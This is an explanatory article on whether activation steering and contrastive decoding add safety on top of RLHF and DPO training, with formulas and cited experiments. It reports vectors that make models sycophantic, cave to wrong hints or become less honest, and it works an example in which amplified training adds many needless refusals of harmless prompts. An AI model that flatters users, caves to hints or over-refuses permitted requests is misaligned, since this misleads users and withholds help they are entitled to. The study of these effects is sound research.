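# Do inference-time safety interventions add anything on top of alignment training?

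## Two ways to make a model safer and the question of whether they add up

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their safe behaviour from training. Developers first train a model to predict text. They then adjust its weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine how it responds, until it follows instructions, answers truthfully more often and refuses dangerous requests. This later adjustment is called alignment training. Other methods leave the weights alone and change the computation while the model is generating an answer. Engineers call running a finished model "inference", so these changes are called inference-time interventions.

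Researchers reported some of the largest gains from inference-time interventions on models with little or no alignment training. The models people use today have had a great deal of it, so an intervention might make them safer, repeat what training has already done, or weaken it.

### How a language model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To choose the next token, it converts each token so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The numbers that pass between the layers are called activations. They hold information about the text, such as its topic, its tone or whether a request looks harmful. A last layer turns the activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the scores into output probabilities. The software draws a token from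 these probabilities, or takes the most likely one (greedy decoding), appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The activations and output probabilities are computed again for every token, so someone can alter them in the middle of an answer without changing the model's weights.

In pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A model that has had only this phase is called a base model. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on alignment training, that a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may well continue with more questions, about Germany and Italy. In a real example from the book, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name,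 then continued with fragments about the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was made by training the same base model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The base model already knew the answer, but it hadn't been trained to answer questions. Safety poses the same problem, since a false or hateful sentence is often a good prediction of what comes next on a web page. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web text is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".

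### What alignment training changes

The remedy that Ouyang and colleagues applied to OpenAI's base model GPT-3 became the standard recipe, and the result, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. It has three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and training continues on these examples with the same next-token objective as before. This is instruction tuning. The weights shift so that answers resembling the demonstrations become more probable.
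2. Labellers rank several answers to the same prompt. A separate reward model learns from the rankings to predict, as a single number, how much people would like a given answer.
3. The instruction-tuned model writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from.

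The ranking and the reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Instruction tuning works token by token and shows the model one answer to imitate, while RLHF, as Lambert describes it, works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid.

InstructGPT's gains over GPT-3 were large but uneven. Labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the trained models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. In tasks such as summarising, they made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language, but Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. How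 much an add-on could help after training therefore depends a good deal on the type of failure.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal as RLHF with less machinery. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the mathematical solution to the RLHF problem. Given a reward and a penalty for drifting, the best possible model assigns probabilities in this proportion:

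trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a large β keeps the model close to where it began. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the ratio of the two probabilities, so developers can train the language model directly on preference data, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. For each pair of answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

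Current recipes use several such stages in sequence. Tülu 3 was trained on roughly a million instruction examples, then a million preference pairs, then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Developers of the leading commercial models use more rounds and publish fewer details. "Alignment training" therefore covers very different amounts of training, and an intervention that helped a lightly tuned model in 2023 may do little for a heavily trained one.

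### Changing the model while it runs

Activation steering adds a fixed direction, the steering vector, to a model's activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed their vectors from pairs of multiple-choice prompts. The prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. The vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations at one layer. The researchers multiplied it by a number they chose, negative to suppress the behaviour, and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. One vector was for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Llama 2 called an all-dessert diet a great idea when this vector was added, and objected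 to the sugar and fat when it was subtracted.

Contrastive decoding changes the output probabilities rather than the activations. It compares two sets of probabilities for the next token, for example from a safer and a less safe model, or from one model under two different prompts, and favours tokens to which the safer source gives a much higher probability. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a small "expert" model and a small "anti-expert" model together adjust the probabilities of a larger one. Another version compares a model specially trained for safety with the standard model. Contrastive decoding needs extra computation at every token because the software has to run more than one model or prompt.

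One reason to use either method on a model that has already had alignment training is that it takes little computation. Panickssery and colleagues computed a steering vector in less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. *IDEEA* (2026), a paper on steering without optimisation, reports needing one run of the model per training example. Einbinder and colleagues point out that fine-tuning is expensive, can reduce general abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the objective or the underlying model changes.

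The other reason is control. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, stress that an operator can apply, remove or adjust steering instantly. A company could in principle strengthen an honesty vector for medical questions and switch it off for fiction, using the same weights for both. Many decoding methods also transfer between models with little change, an advantage that the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) emphasises.

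However, an intervention that changes an already safe answer can make it less helpful or coherent, and Einbinder and colleagues criticize most decoding-time methods for not limiting how often this happens. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that changing activations can damage the model's task-specific knowledge. The risk is greater for a well-trained model because more of its answers are already safe.

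### Four possible results

Suppose alignment training and an intervention each make a base model safer when used alone. Using them together can have one of four effects.

- They add: training teaches a model to refuse requests for weapons, a steering vector makes it flatter users less, and the combined model has both improvements in full.
- They overlap: training has already stopped the model from repeating a popular myth, so a truthfulness intervention aimed at that myth has nothing left to correct.
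- They reinforce each other: training gives the model a clear internal representation of refusal, and a steering vector can then strengthen it, where in the base model there was little to strengthen.
- They interfere: a vector that normally increases refusal makes a model refuse less once fine-tuning has changed its activations.

There is some evidence for each. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat further on seven behaviours and then steered it. For three of the seven, steering moved the behaviour further than fine-tuning had, in both directions. For refusal, adding the steering vector on top of fine-tuning lowered the refusal score. The same method can evidently add to training for one behaviour and interfere with it for another. However, the training here was a short extra round on multiple-choice answers, applied to a model that had already been through RLHF.

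The case for overlap comes mainly from research on truthfulness. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, notes that earlier papers reported gains of 12 to 33 points for base or lightly tuned models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, his own versions of three well-known methods scored one or two points below plain greedy decoding, though his samples of 100 to 200 questions are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Sun suggests that instruction tuning may already provide much of the benefit these methods can offer, but he acknowledges that his experiments do not test this.

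The formula behind DPO gives a reason to expect that some methods that act on output probabilities overlap with alignment training. Einbinder and colleagues describe how several of these methods multiply the probability of each token by the exponential of a safety score. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by the exponential of a reward. If the score and the reward favour the same answers, adding the intervention is roughly equivalent to having trained with a smaller β. The intervention then pushes the model further in the direction training already moved it, which helps only to the extent that training did not go far enough.

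Alignment training and steering could also plausibly reinforce each other, because a steering vector taken from a model's own activations can work only if those activations already distinguish safe from unsafe. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. In *AntiPaSTO*, Clark (2026) observed that the ease of steering seven models from the open Olmo-3 family varied with their stage of training, but left a systematic study to others. Ostermann and colleagues also list the interaction between steering and RLHF as an open problem, and warn that steering could circumvent what training put in place.

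### Three questions, three comparisons

Papers on interventions address different questions, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does it work on this model? | Any one model, with and without the intervention |
| Does it add to training? | The trained model with the intervention, against the trained model alone |
| Is it better than training? | The base model with the intervention, against the trained model alone |

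*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that adjusting as few as 20% of the tokens generated by strong base models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, matched or even beat heavily trained versions. This supports using the intervention instead of training, but it doesn't show whether the same adjustment would improve the trained versions, where it might do nothing. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's instruction-tuned Gemma models. They found that no steering method made the models express a target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. Even so, steering could still be worth adding to the prompt or to training, because the comparison didn't test those combinations.

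Most papers start from a chat model that has already had alignment training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B under malicious system prompts, which are hidden instructions that push the model to be dishonest or dismissive. It found that steering restored the better behaviour. On a model like this, the first two questions in the table have the same answer. The experiment measures the add-on effect, which is the change an intervention makes to an alignment-trained model. That may be all someone needs to know to decide whether to switch the intervention on.

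However, an experiment on the chat model alone cannot reveal overlap. Suppose a steering vector reduces harmful answers from 10 in every 100 to 7 on a chat model. On a comparable model without alignment training, the same vector might reduce them from 60 to 57, or from 60 to 20. In the second case, training probably already prevents most of the harmful answers that the vector could prevent, although comparing drops from such different starting points is a separate problem. The chat model shows the same three-point gain either way. The difference matters to anyone who plans to keep the intervention for the next version of the model, because more training of the same kind could also remove the three failures that the vector now prevents.

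## What steering changes inside a model that training has already changed

A steering vector may prevent failures that more training would not remove, depending partly on how each method changes the model's activations. If training has already moved the activations in the direction of the vector, adding the vector only moves them further that way. If training moved them in another direction, or only for certain kinds of prompt, the vector may still correct some of the remaining failures. The mathematics mostly supports the first possibility. Experiments support it in part, but few of them tested steering a model further towards a behaviour it had already been trained on.

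### The formula for a steering vector

Each layer of a language model adds its own result to a token's activations. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and steering adds one more term to it, the steering vector v. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, give the standard recipe as a difference between two averages, followed by an addition:

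v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

new activation = old activation + α × v

Here α is the steering strength and can be negative. Researchers differ on which layer to use and on whether to add the vector at every token or only at some. A few rotate the activation towards v instead of adding v to it. Adding v also changes the activation's size, and a large α can push the activation outside the range that later layers learned to handle.

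The effect of steering on the text is easy to work out at the last layer. Each token has a fixed list of numbers, u, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product h · u, which multiplies the activation h by u entry by entry and sums the results. Adding αv to h therefore changes each token's score by α(v · u), making tokens whose u points in a similar direction to v more likely and the rest less likely. A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers before it affects the scores, so its effect is harder to predict.

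### Why a training step resembles a steering step

Suppose that the preferred and the rejected answer in a preference pair are each a single token. The model's preference between them, as a difference of log probabilities, is then

log P(preferred) − log P(rejected) = h · (u₊ − u₋)

where u₊ and u₋ belong to the preferred and the rejected token. The term that makes all the probabilities sum to one is the same for both tokens, so it cancels. The quickest way to widen this gap by changing h is to move h in the direction u₊ − u₋. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, use this fact to describe one step of gradient descent, the procedure that training repeats to improve a model little by little. On a simple preference objective, averaged over many pairs, the step is

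new activation = old activation + η × mean(u₊ − u₋)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. This is the steering formula, with η in place of α and another average difference in place of v. The same holds at earlier layers once the direction has been traced back through the layers above.

The equivalence does not fully carry over to real training, which changes the weights, because Wolf and colleagues let the gradient act directly on the activations. In a single linear layer, a training step computed from one example moves the output for a new prompt in the same direction, but by an amount proportional to the dot product between the layer's inputs for the new prompt and the training example. Training can therefore change the layer's output a lot for prompts that resemble its examples and hardly at all for others, whereas a steering vector shifts it equally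 for every prompt. Even if the training and steering directions matched, steering could still help on prompts unlike the training data.

The objective in this derivation is also simpler than DPO's, because it has no frozen copy of the starting model and gives no extra weight to pairs ranked in the wrong order. Real training takes many steps, each starting from a model that earlier steps have changed. Wolf and colleagues point out that fine-tuning adds up many small changes for several behaviours, while steering takes one large step for one behaviour.

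Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, go from a single step to the whole of DPO. Using an approximation that they credit to Raina and colleagues (2025), they write

activation after DPO ≈ activation before DPO + α × d

with nearly the same direction d for every prompt. If a steering vector also points along d, adding it to the DPO-trained model just increases α. The formula behind DPO led to a similar conclusion about interventions on output probabilities, which can amount to training with a smaller β.

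Jafari and colleagues note several caveats. The algebra gives a different direction for each pair of tokens, so it does not by itself imply a common d. For answers longer than one token, the identity is exact only at the first token where the two answers differ. The common direction comes from treating the model as roughly linear near its starting point, and this approximation is probably less accurate after longer training.

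Their own experiments partly test this. They used DPO to train small additions to a model's attention layers so that the model would express a requested concept, then compared the average shift in the activations with the mean-difference vector for the same concept. How closely the two agreed varied from concept to concept, so researchers should measure the overlap in direction for each behaviour instead of assuming it.

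### How much the vector is guaranteed to add

A further push in the same direction also has less and less effect on the score once a model does well. Wolf and colleagues score a model's behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so that −1 means always misaligned and +1 always aligned. If the score before steering is B₀, they prove that under certain assumptions the score afterwards is at least

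tanh(s + arctanh(B₀))

The function tanh has the shape of a stretched S that flattens out near −1 and +1, and arctanh is its inverse. The shift s grows with the strength of the vector and with how clearly the vector separates aligned from misaligned answers. The formula is easier to grasp in terms of odds, since steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least e²ˢ. For s = 0.5 that is a factor of about 2.7, with these results:

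| Score before steering | Guaranteed score after | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | −0.87 | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| 0 | 0.46 | 50% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 10% | 4% |

The guaranteed gain is 0.46 for a model that starts at 0, but only 0.12 for a model that starts at 0.80. The vector multiplies the odds by the same factor in both cases, and the second gain is smaller only because the curve flattens. The difference therefore doesn't show that training had already produced most of the vector's effect. The same problem affects the first row, because the curve also flattens at the low end. A base model that almost never gives a safe answer may gain less from steering than a half-trained one, even if training hasn't changed the base model's behaviour at all.

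The guarantee needs strong assumptions. The change at the last layer must grow in proportion to the vector's strength, which Wolf and colleagues confirmed for small strengths. It must also separate every aligned answer from every misaligned one by some minimum margin, although a relaxed version of the theorem allows a few improbable exceptions. The basic theorem covers one-token answers that are either aligned or misaligned, and the appendices extend it to longer answers and finer scores.

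Even where the assumptions hold, the formula gives only a minimum and predicts actual behaviour poorly. Wolf and colleagues estimated the parameter that controls s directly from the activations of Llama 2 13B and its chat version, and got values between 0.1 and 0.4. To fit the behaviour they observed, they needed values between 0.5 and 3. The theorem also doesn't imply that s stays the same after training. Training could separate safe from unsafe answers more cleanly, which would raise s, or rearrange the activations so that a vector computed before training no longer separates those answers.

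Their experiments don't show how much safer steering could have made the chat model, because they steered the base model towards harmless and non-racist answers but the chat model towards harmful and racist ones. Both sets of results followed the predicted S-shaped curve, and a strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of the score.

The side effects of steering need not shrink along with its benefits. Wolf and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how often a steered model answers unrelated questions correctly. For weak steering, this limit falls with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the drop. The limit does not depend on the starting score B₀. All else being equal, a model that starts at 0.80 would therefore get about a quarter of the guaranteed improvement for the same loss of accuracy. The balance may be even worse for chat models. Steering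 added random changes to the scores of candidate answers, and the spread of these changes grew by about 0.5 per unit of strength in the chat model, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 in the base model. The two models were steered with different vectors, though, so training may not be the cause.

### Experiments that put a vector in place of training

If training mainly moves activations along a fixed direction, adding that direction to the model before that training should reproduce some of the effect. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested this for context grounding, which is a model's tendency to follow a passage in the prompt when the passage contradicts the model's memory. They computed a grounding vector from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, by taking its average activation when it followed the passage and subtracting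 its average activation when it followed its memory. They then trained nine versions of the model, one of them with DPO on 4,500 preference pairs.

The main comparison used 137 questions that the starting model could answer from memory. When the prompt included a contradicting passage, the model followed the passage on 64 of them. Adding the vector raised this to 80, and DPO raised it to 104. The gain from steering was therefore 40% of the gain from DPO, while random vectors of the same length had no such effect. At this strength, the vector disturbed the output probabilities more than Gupta and Gupta's own limit for side effects allowed. The largest strength that passed all their checks achieved 35% of DPO's gain and did not turn any success into a failure. Increasing the strength beyond the one that gave 80 lowered the count to 77.

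Gupta and Gupta also subtracted the vector from the DPO version. This lowered its rate of following the passage to 0.425, compared with 0.701 when they subtracted a random vector, so the trained model still relied on the direction. They recomputed the grounding vector at five points during DPO training and compared each result with the original using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity never fell below 0.968, even though grounding had improved greatly by the first of these points. DPO apparently increased the model's use of a direction it already had.

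However, Gupta and Gupta subtracted the vector from the DPO model but never added it, so they did not measure whether steering improves on DPO alone. A recovery of 40% is compatible both with complete overlap, where steering after DPO would achieve nothing, and with the two methods together doing better than DPO alone. The figure also compares totals, so it does not show that steering and DPO corrected the same questions. There is an indirect reason to think many were the same. DPO tended to change answers where the starting model had favoured its memory by a small margin, and a weak push in the right direction would probably flip those answers first too.

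They did test steering combined with a prompt, though not with training. A prompt designed to encourage grounding raised the rate from 0.467 to 0.555, and steering alone, at the strength that passed the checks, raised it to 0.569. Using both raised it to 0.606, compared with about 0.66 if the two gains had added in full. This suggests some overlap, but the shortfall is only about seven questions, and even the improvement over the prompt alone could be due to chance.

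The starting model in this audit had already been through Alibaba's alignment training, so the rise from 64 to 80 is what steering added on top of that training. General alignment training had left a good deal of room to improve grounding, and steering made part of that improvement. It is still unknown only whether steering adds anything on top of DPO aimed at the same behaviour.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, computed a steering vector from the change that training had made. They studied caving, in which a model that can answer a multiple-choice question correctly switches to a wrong option after the prompt hints at it, such as when the user writes "I think the answer is B". They compared Meta's base model Llama-3.1-8B with a version that had Tülu 3's instruction tuning. Using prompts without hints, they subtracted the base model's average activation at one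 early layer from the tuned model's, then added the difference to the base model.

On 120 prompts with hints, the steered base model chose the hinted wrong answer in 87% of cases, compared with 78% for the instruction-tuned model. The base model chose it in about 18% of cases, both without steering and with a random vector of similar length added. One vector therefore made the base model follow wrong hints slightly more often than the tuned model did after training on 939,000 examples.

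The vector reproduced much less of training's effect on accuracy. Without a hint, the steered base model answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the tuned model. There are also reasons to be cautious about the caving result. Gupta and colleagues used a single random vector as the control, and 45 of the 120 prompts shared a question with the prompts used to derive the steering vector. They also chose the questions because another aligned model had caved on them, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often models cave in general. They did not add the vector to the tuned model, so this result again shows only the effect of steering on its own.

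### Steerability after each stage of training

If training leaves less for a steering vector to change, a model should become harder to steer as its training proceeds. The Olmo-3 family allows a rough test because its developers have released a checkpoint after each training stage. Clark tried to steer these models to be more honest and less honest when they judged everyday moral dilemmas. His score rises when answers change in the intended direction, and falls when they change in the wrong direction or when answers to unrelated questions change, such as one about a favourite colour.

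The base model scored 0.0 and the instruction-tuned model 1.8. Training then split into two branches. On the chat and instruction-following branch, which included explicit safety data, the score fell to 0.6 after DPO. On the step-by-step reasoning branch, it was 1.2 after DPO and rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

The low score after DPO on the safety branch is what we would expect from overlap, but these results are too small and noisy to be strong evidence. The same method scored 31.2 on Google's Gemma-3-1B, and repeated runs typically varied by 5 to 7 points, more than most of the differences between stages. The base model's zero may only mean that it could not follow the test's instructions. The score also depends on how much the model shifts between a more honest and a less honest setting, so a safety-trained model that resists being made dishonest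 would score poorly, even though most developers would want that resistance.

Clark's method trains an adjustable rotation of the model's weight matrices, which an operator can set to either direction, rather than adding a mean-difference vector. On Gemma-3-1B, plain vector addition scored zero. If the Olmo-3 pattern is real, the kind of training matters more than the amount, since the reasoning model was the easiest to steer after its final stage. Clark hypothesizes, but did not separately test, that safety training installs output filters that block persona changes, while reasoning training keeps the internal structure flexible.

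He does give one example of steering that moved a trained model where prompting did not. On questions about honesty, Olmo-3-7B-Think leaned the same way whether the prompt told it to be honest or dishonest. Steering shifted its preference by 0.6 log-odds towards honesty and by 0.2 away from it. These shifts are small, but they suggest that steering along a direction can still change a model's preference after training, even when instructions no longer do.

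### What training may leave for a vector to correct

Training can succeed at its own objective without affecting a related behaviour. Several of Gupta and Gupta's nine versions were trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to questions about supplied documents. One version's score on such questions rose from 0.44 to 0.56. Its grounding on a test with contradicting passages rose by an average of only 0.006 across four runs, which is indistinguishable from zero. The eight attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another) that mattered most for grounding were the same before and after training. Such a model has probably kept a usable grounding direction that its rewards did not train, and a steering vector could help it about as much as it helped the starting model. Gupta and Gupta did not steer these versions, so this is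 a prediction.

A behaviour can also depend on more than one direction. In the same audit, a second grounding vector, computed differently, had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 with the first. When Gupta and Gupta blocked one direction and steered along the other, steering still worked in three of four tests. Training that strengthens one direction could therefore leave the other available for steering.

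Training sometimes makes the failure worse. Gupta and colleagues compared successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 and found that the final reinforcement learning stage increased the influence of misleading hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. More training of this kind would not remove the failures that an intervention prevents. The researchers also tested an intervention on the alignment-trained chat version of Gemma-2-2b, cutting the model's attention to the hint to a tenth of its normal weight rather than adding a vector. This removed 75% of the caving that the hint had caused, a large effect on top of training. It also removed 76% of the improvement from correct hints. The intervention made the model less responsive to hints in general, whereas a useful assistant should be able to tell good hints from bad ones.

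In some cases, training also seems to create the difference that a steering vector needs. Researchers often obtain a safety vector by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. Wolf and colleagues could not use this contrast to make their base model refuse, because the model complied with both kinds of request. They contrasted refusals with harmful answers instead. A chat model treats harmful and harmless requests differently, so the contrast between them contains information about refusing. This is a reason to expect some training to make a model easier to steer towards safety, at least until it refuses nearly everything it should.

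Steering vectors that point in similar directions can still have different effects. Gupta and colleagues computed a second vector for instruction tuning from general prompts that were not multiple-choice questions. Its cosine similarity with their original vector was about 0.7, which is very high for vectors with thousands of entries. Yet it caused caving in only 28% of cases, compared with 87% for the original.

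*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) raises a more basic objection. The arguments for overlap treat a behaviour as a direction in the space of activations. If so, adding more of the direction should produce more of the behaviour, and adding two directions together should produce both behaviours. Hewitt found counterexamples to both rules in widely used language models. One vector steers for four different tasks at four different strengths. Some pairs of vectors each steer for their own task but, when added together, steer for an unrelated third task.

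If DPO resembles adding a vector, then steering a DPO-trained model resembles adding two, and the combined effect may not be predictable from their separate effects. Even a steering vector that points along DPO's direction could behave differently once training has changed how much of that direction is present.

Hewitt searched for his vectors with gradient descent, so they prove that such cases exist but don't show that they are common among ordinary mean-difference vectors. He sees no good reason to regard mean-difference vectors as more natural than his own, but he accepts that some directions may really be linear. Gupta and Gupta's vector behaved fairly well by this standard. Grounding rose steadily as they increased the steering strength, then dipped at the highest setting. Hewitt advises relying on strong evaluations of what an intervention does. For a trained model, that means steering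 the trained model itself and measuring the result.

### Steering vectors used during training

Developers can also use a steering vector during training and remove it before release. Chen and colleagues computed vectors from the difference between a model's activations on a reference answer and on its own answer. They added these vectors at a middle layer while fine-tuning the model on the reference answers. They removed the vectors at test time, so any improvement had to be stored in the weights.

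On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning brought the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to 59.1% accuracy. Adding the average vector during training raised this to 62.9%. A version that rotated the activations using a separate vector for each problem reached 64.1%, while random vectors lowered accuracy to 54.8%. Across three Qwen models and four datasets, the version with separate vectors beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 combinations. With the same settings, it gained an average of only 0.23 points on Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and colleagues attribute this small gain mainly to a poor choice of layer for that model.

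Chen and colleagues also used steering vectors in reinforcement learning. GRPO compares the rewards of different attempts at the same problem, so the model normally learns nothing when every attempt fails and gets the same reward. They adjusted the credit for wrong attempts using a direction that separates correct attempts from incorrect ones. This let the model learn from those problems, and it improved on mathematics tests outside the training data.

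In a model fine-tuned with a steering vector, adding the vector again at inference time eliminated the gain. This is a little surprising, since the vector was active throughout training. One plausible explanation is that the vector represents the gap between the model's original answers and the reference answers. Once training has closed most of that gap, adding the vector again pushes the activations too far.

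Chen and colleagues tested mathematics, code and reasoning, so a vector for honesty or refusal might behave differently. Still, a developer who has trained a model with a safety vector has little reason to expect the same vector to work as an extra safeguard after training. A vector recomputed from the trained model might work better, because it would measure whatever difference remained.

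## Contrastive decoding on an aligned model

Contrastive decoding adjusts a model's output probabilities by comparing them with a second set. RLHF and DPO also aim to change the output probabilities, so the overlap with alignment training is easier to calculate for contrastive decoding than for steering. If the second set comes from the same model before preference training, the contrast only strengthens what that training taught. A different model, prompt or reward can add new information, though that information is not always useful.

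### A stronger dose of the same signal

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, begin from the formula behind DPO. The reference model is the one from which preference training started, usually an instruction-tuned version. If y is a complete answer to a given prompt and r(y) is its reward, the best possible trained model has the probabilities

P_trained(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z

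Here β is again the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log P_trained(y) − log P_ref(y) = r(y) ÷ β − log Z

The gap on the left is the reward, rescaled and shifted by an amount that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Contrastive decoding with the reference model as its second source adds α times this gap to the trained model's log probabilities. The constant terms drop out, and the result is

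P_new(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp((1 + α) × r(y) ÷ β)

This is the first formula with β/(1 + α) in place of β. A contrast with α = 1 produces the model that training with half the penalty would have produced. The reward is unchanged, so the contrast is no better than the original training at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

To see how this can affect refusals, suppose each prompt has only two possible answers, a refusal and a compliant reply. The reference model refuses a certain harmful prompt half the time, and training raises the refusal rate to 90%. Training also makes the model more likely to refuse a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous.

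| | Reference model | After training | With the contrast, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of the harmful prompt | 50% | 90% | 98.8% |
| Refusals of the harmless prompt | 5% | 15% | 37% |

With α = 1, the contrast multiplies the odds of a refusal by the same factor that training did. On the harmful prompt, training raised the odds from 1 to 9, so the contrast raises them to 81, a refusal probability of 98.8%. On the harmless prompt, training multiplied the odds by about 3.4, so the contrast multiplies them by 3.4 again and raises the refusal probability to 37%.

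The contrast prevents about 9 harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts and adds about 22 needless refusals per 100 harmless ones. The tradeoff is worse in practice because most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 100 is harmful and these rates hold, then across 10,000 prompts the contrast prevents about 9 harmful answers and adds roughly 2,200 needless refusals.

The over-refusal comes from the training, not from contrastive decoding itself. Contrasting the model with its own reference amplifies whatever change training made, good or bad. If training had instead lowered refusals of the harmless prompt from 5% to 2%, the same contrast would have lowered them further, to 0.8%.

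### When the contrast adds a second signal

Now suppose the contrast comes from another pair of sources, such as one model under a safe and an unsafe system prompt. Let s(y) be the gap between their log probabilities. Adding α × s(y) to the trained model's log probabilities gives

P_new(y) ∝ P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β + α × s(y))

The exponent has two terms, as if developers had trained the model on two rewards at once. If s(y) favours the same answers as r(y) to the same degree, the second term just strengthens the effect of r(y). The second term adds something where the two disagree and s(y) is right. In the example, a contrast that multiplied the odds of refusal by 9 on the harmful prompt and had no effect on the harmless one would give refusal rates of 98.8% and 15%, achieving the whole safety gain with no added over-refusal. A contrast that responded to alarming words regardless of context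 would raise both rates.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make the second term explicit by subtracting a multiple of a separate safety cost from the reward. They use a small set of prompts to find the multiple that keeps the average cost within a chosen limit.

### Whole answers and single tokens

These formulas are exact only for complete answers. Decoding software applies the contrast one token at a time, which can give different results even in a very simple case.

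Suppose an answer can open with "Sure" or "Well", and the reference model and the trained model both give each word a probability of 50%. "Sure" has only one possible ending. After "Well", the reference model produces a careful or a careless ending with equal probability, while the trained model produces the careful one 90% of the time. A model trained with half the penalty would open with "Well" 62% of the time, because the answer with the highest reward begins that way. Token-by-token contrast would still open with "Well" 50% of the time, because the two models assign the same probabilities to the first word.

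Computing exact next-token probabilities would require summing over every possible continuation, and there are far too many. So Chittepu and colleagues apply their theory directly only to procedures that choose between complete answers, and describe the token-level version as a heuristic.

To measure the error, Liu and colleagues trained summarisation models with several values of β and compared them with the token-level approximation. When a language model judged the summaries, the results agreed well, even for large α. They also ran a stricter test, measuring how often each model gave the better of two summaries the higher probability. On that test, the gap between the approximation and the retrained models widened as α rose above zero.

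### Contrasting a trained model with its own reference

Liu and colleagues call their method decoding-time realignment, or DeRa. The model they decode has already had preference training, and the second signal is its own reference model. At each token, the software combines the two models' scores before turning them into probabilities:

new score = (1 + α) × trained score − α × reference score

Setting α to 0 gives the trained model, and setting it to −1 gives the reference model. Values in between weaken the effect of training, and values above 0 strengthen it. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the same identity to readjust models whose performance falls short after training.

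The best alignment strength varied from model to model. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, a model trained by reinforcement learning improved with α above zero, and retraining with a smaller β confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong. For a version trained with DPO on the same task, DeRa results suggested that weaker alignment would work better. Liu and colleagues also tried values of α from −1 to 1 on Zephyr-7B, a public chat model trained with DPO. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational quality, was already close to its best at α = 0. A version retrained at half the alignment strength scored almost as well (7.23 against 7.37 out of 10) and was better at mathematics.

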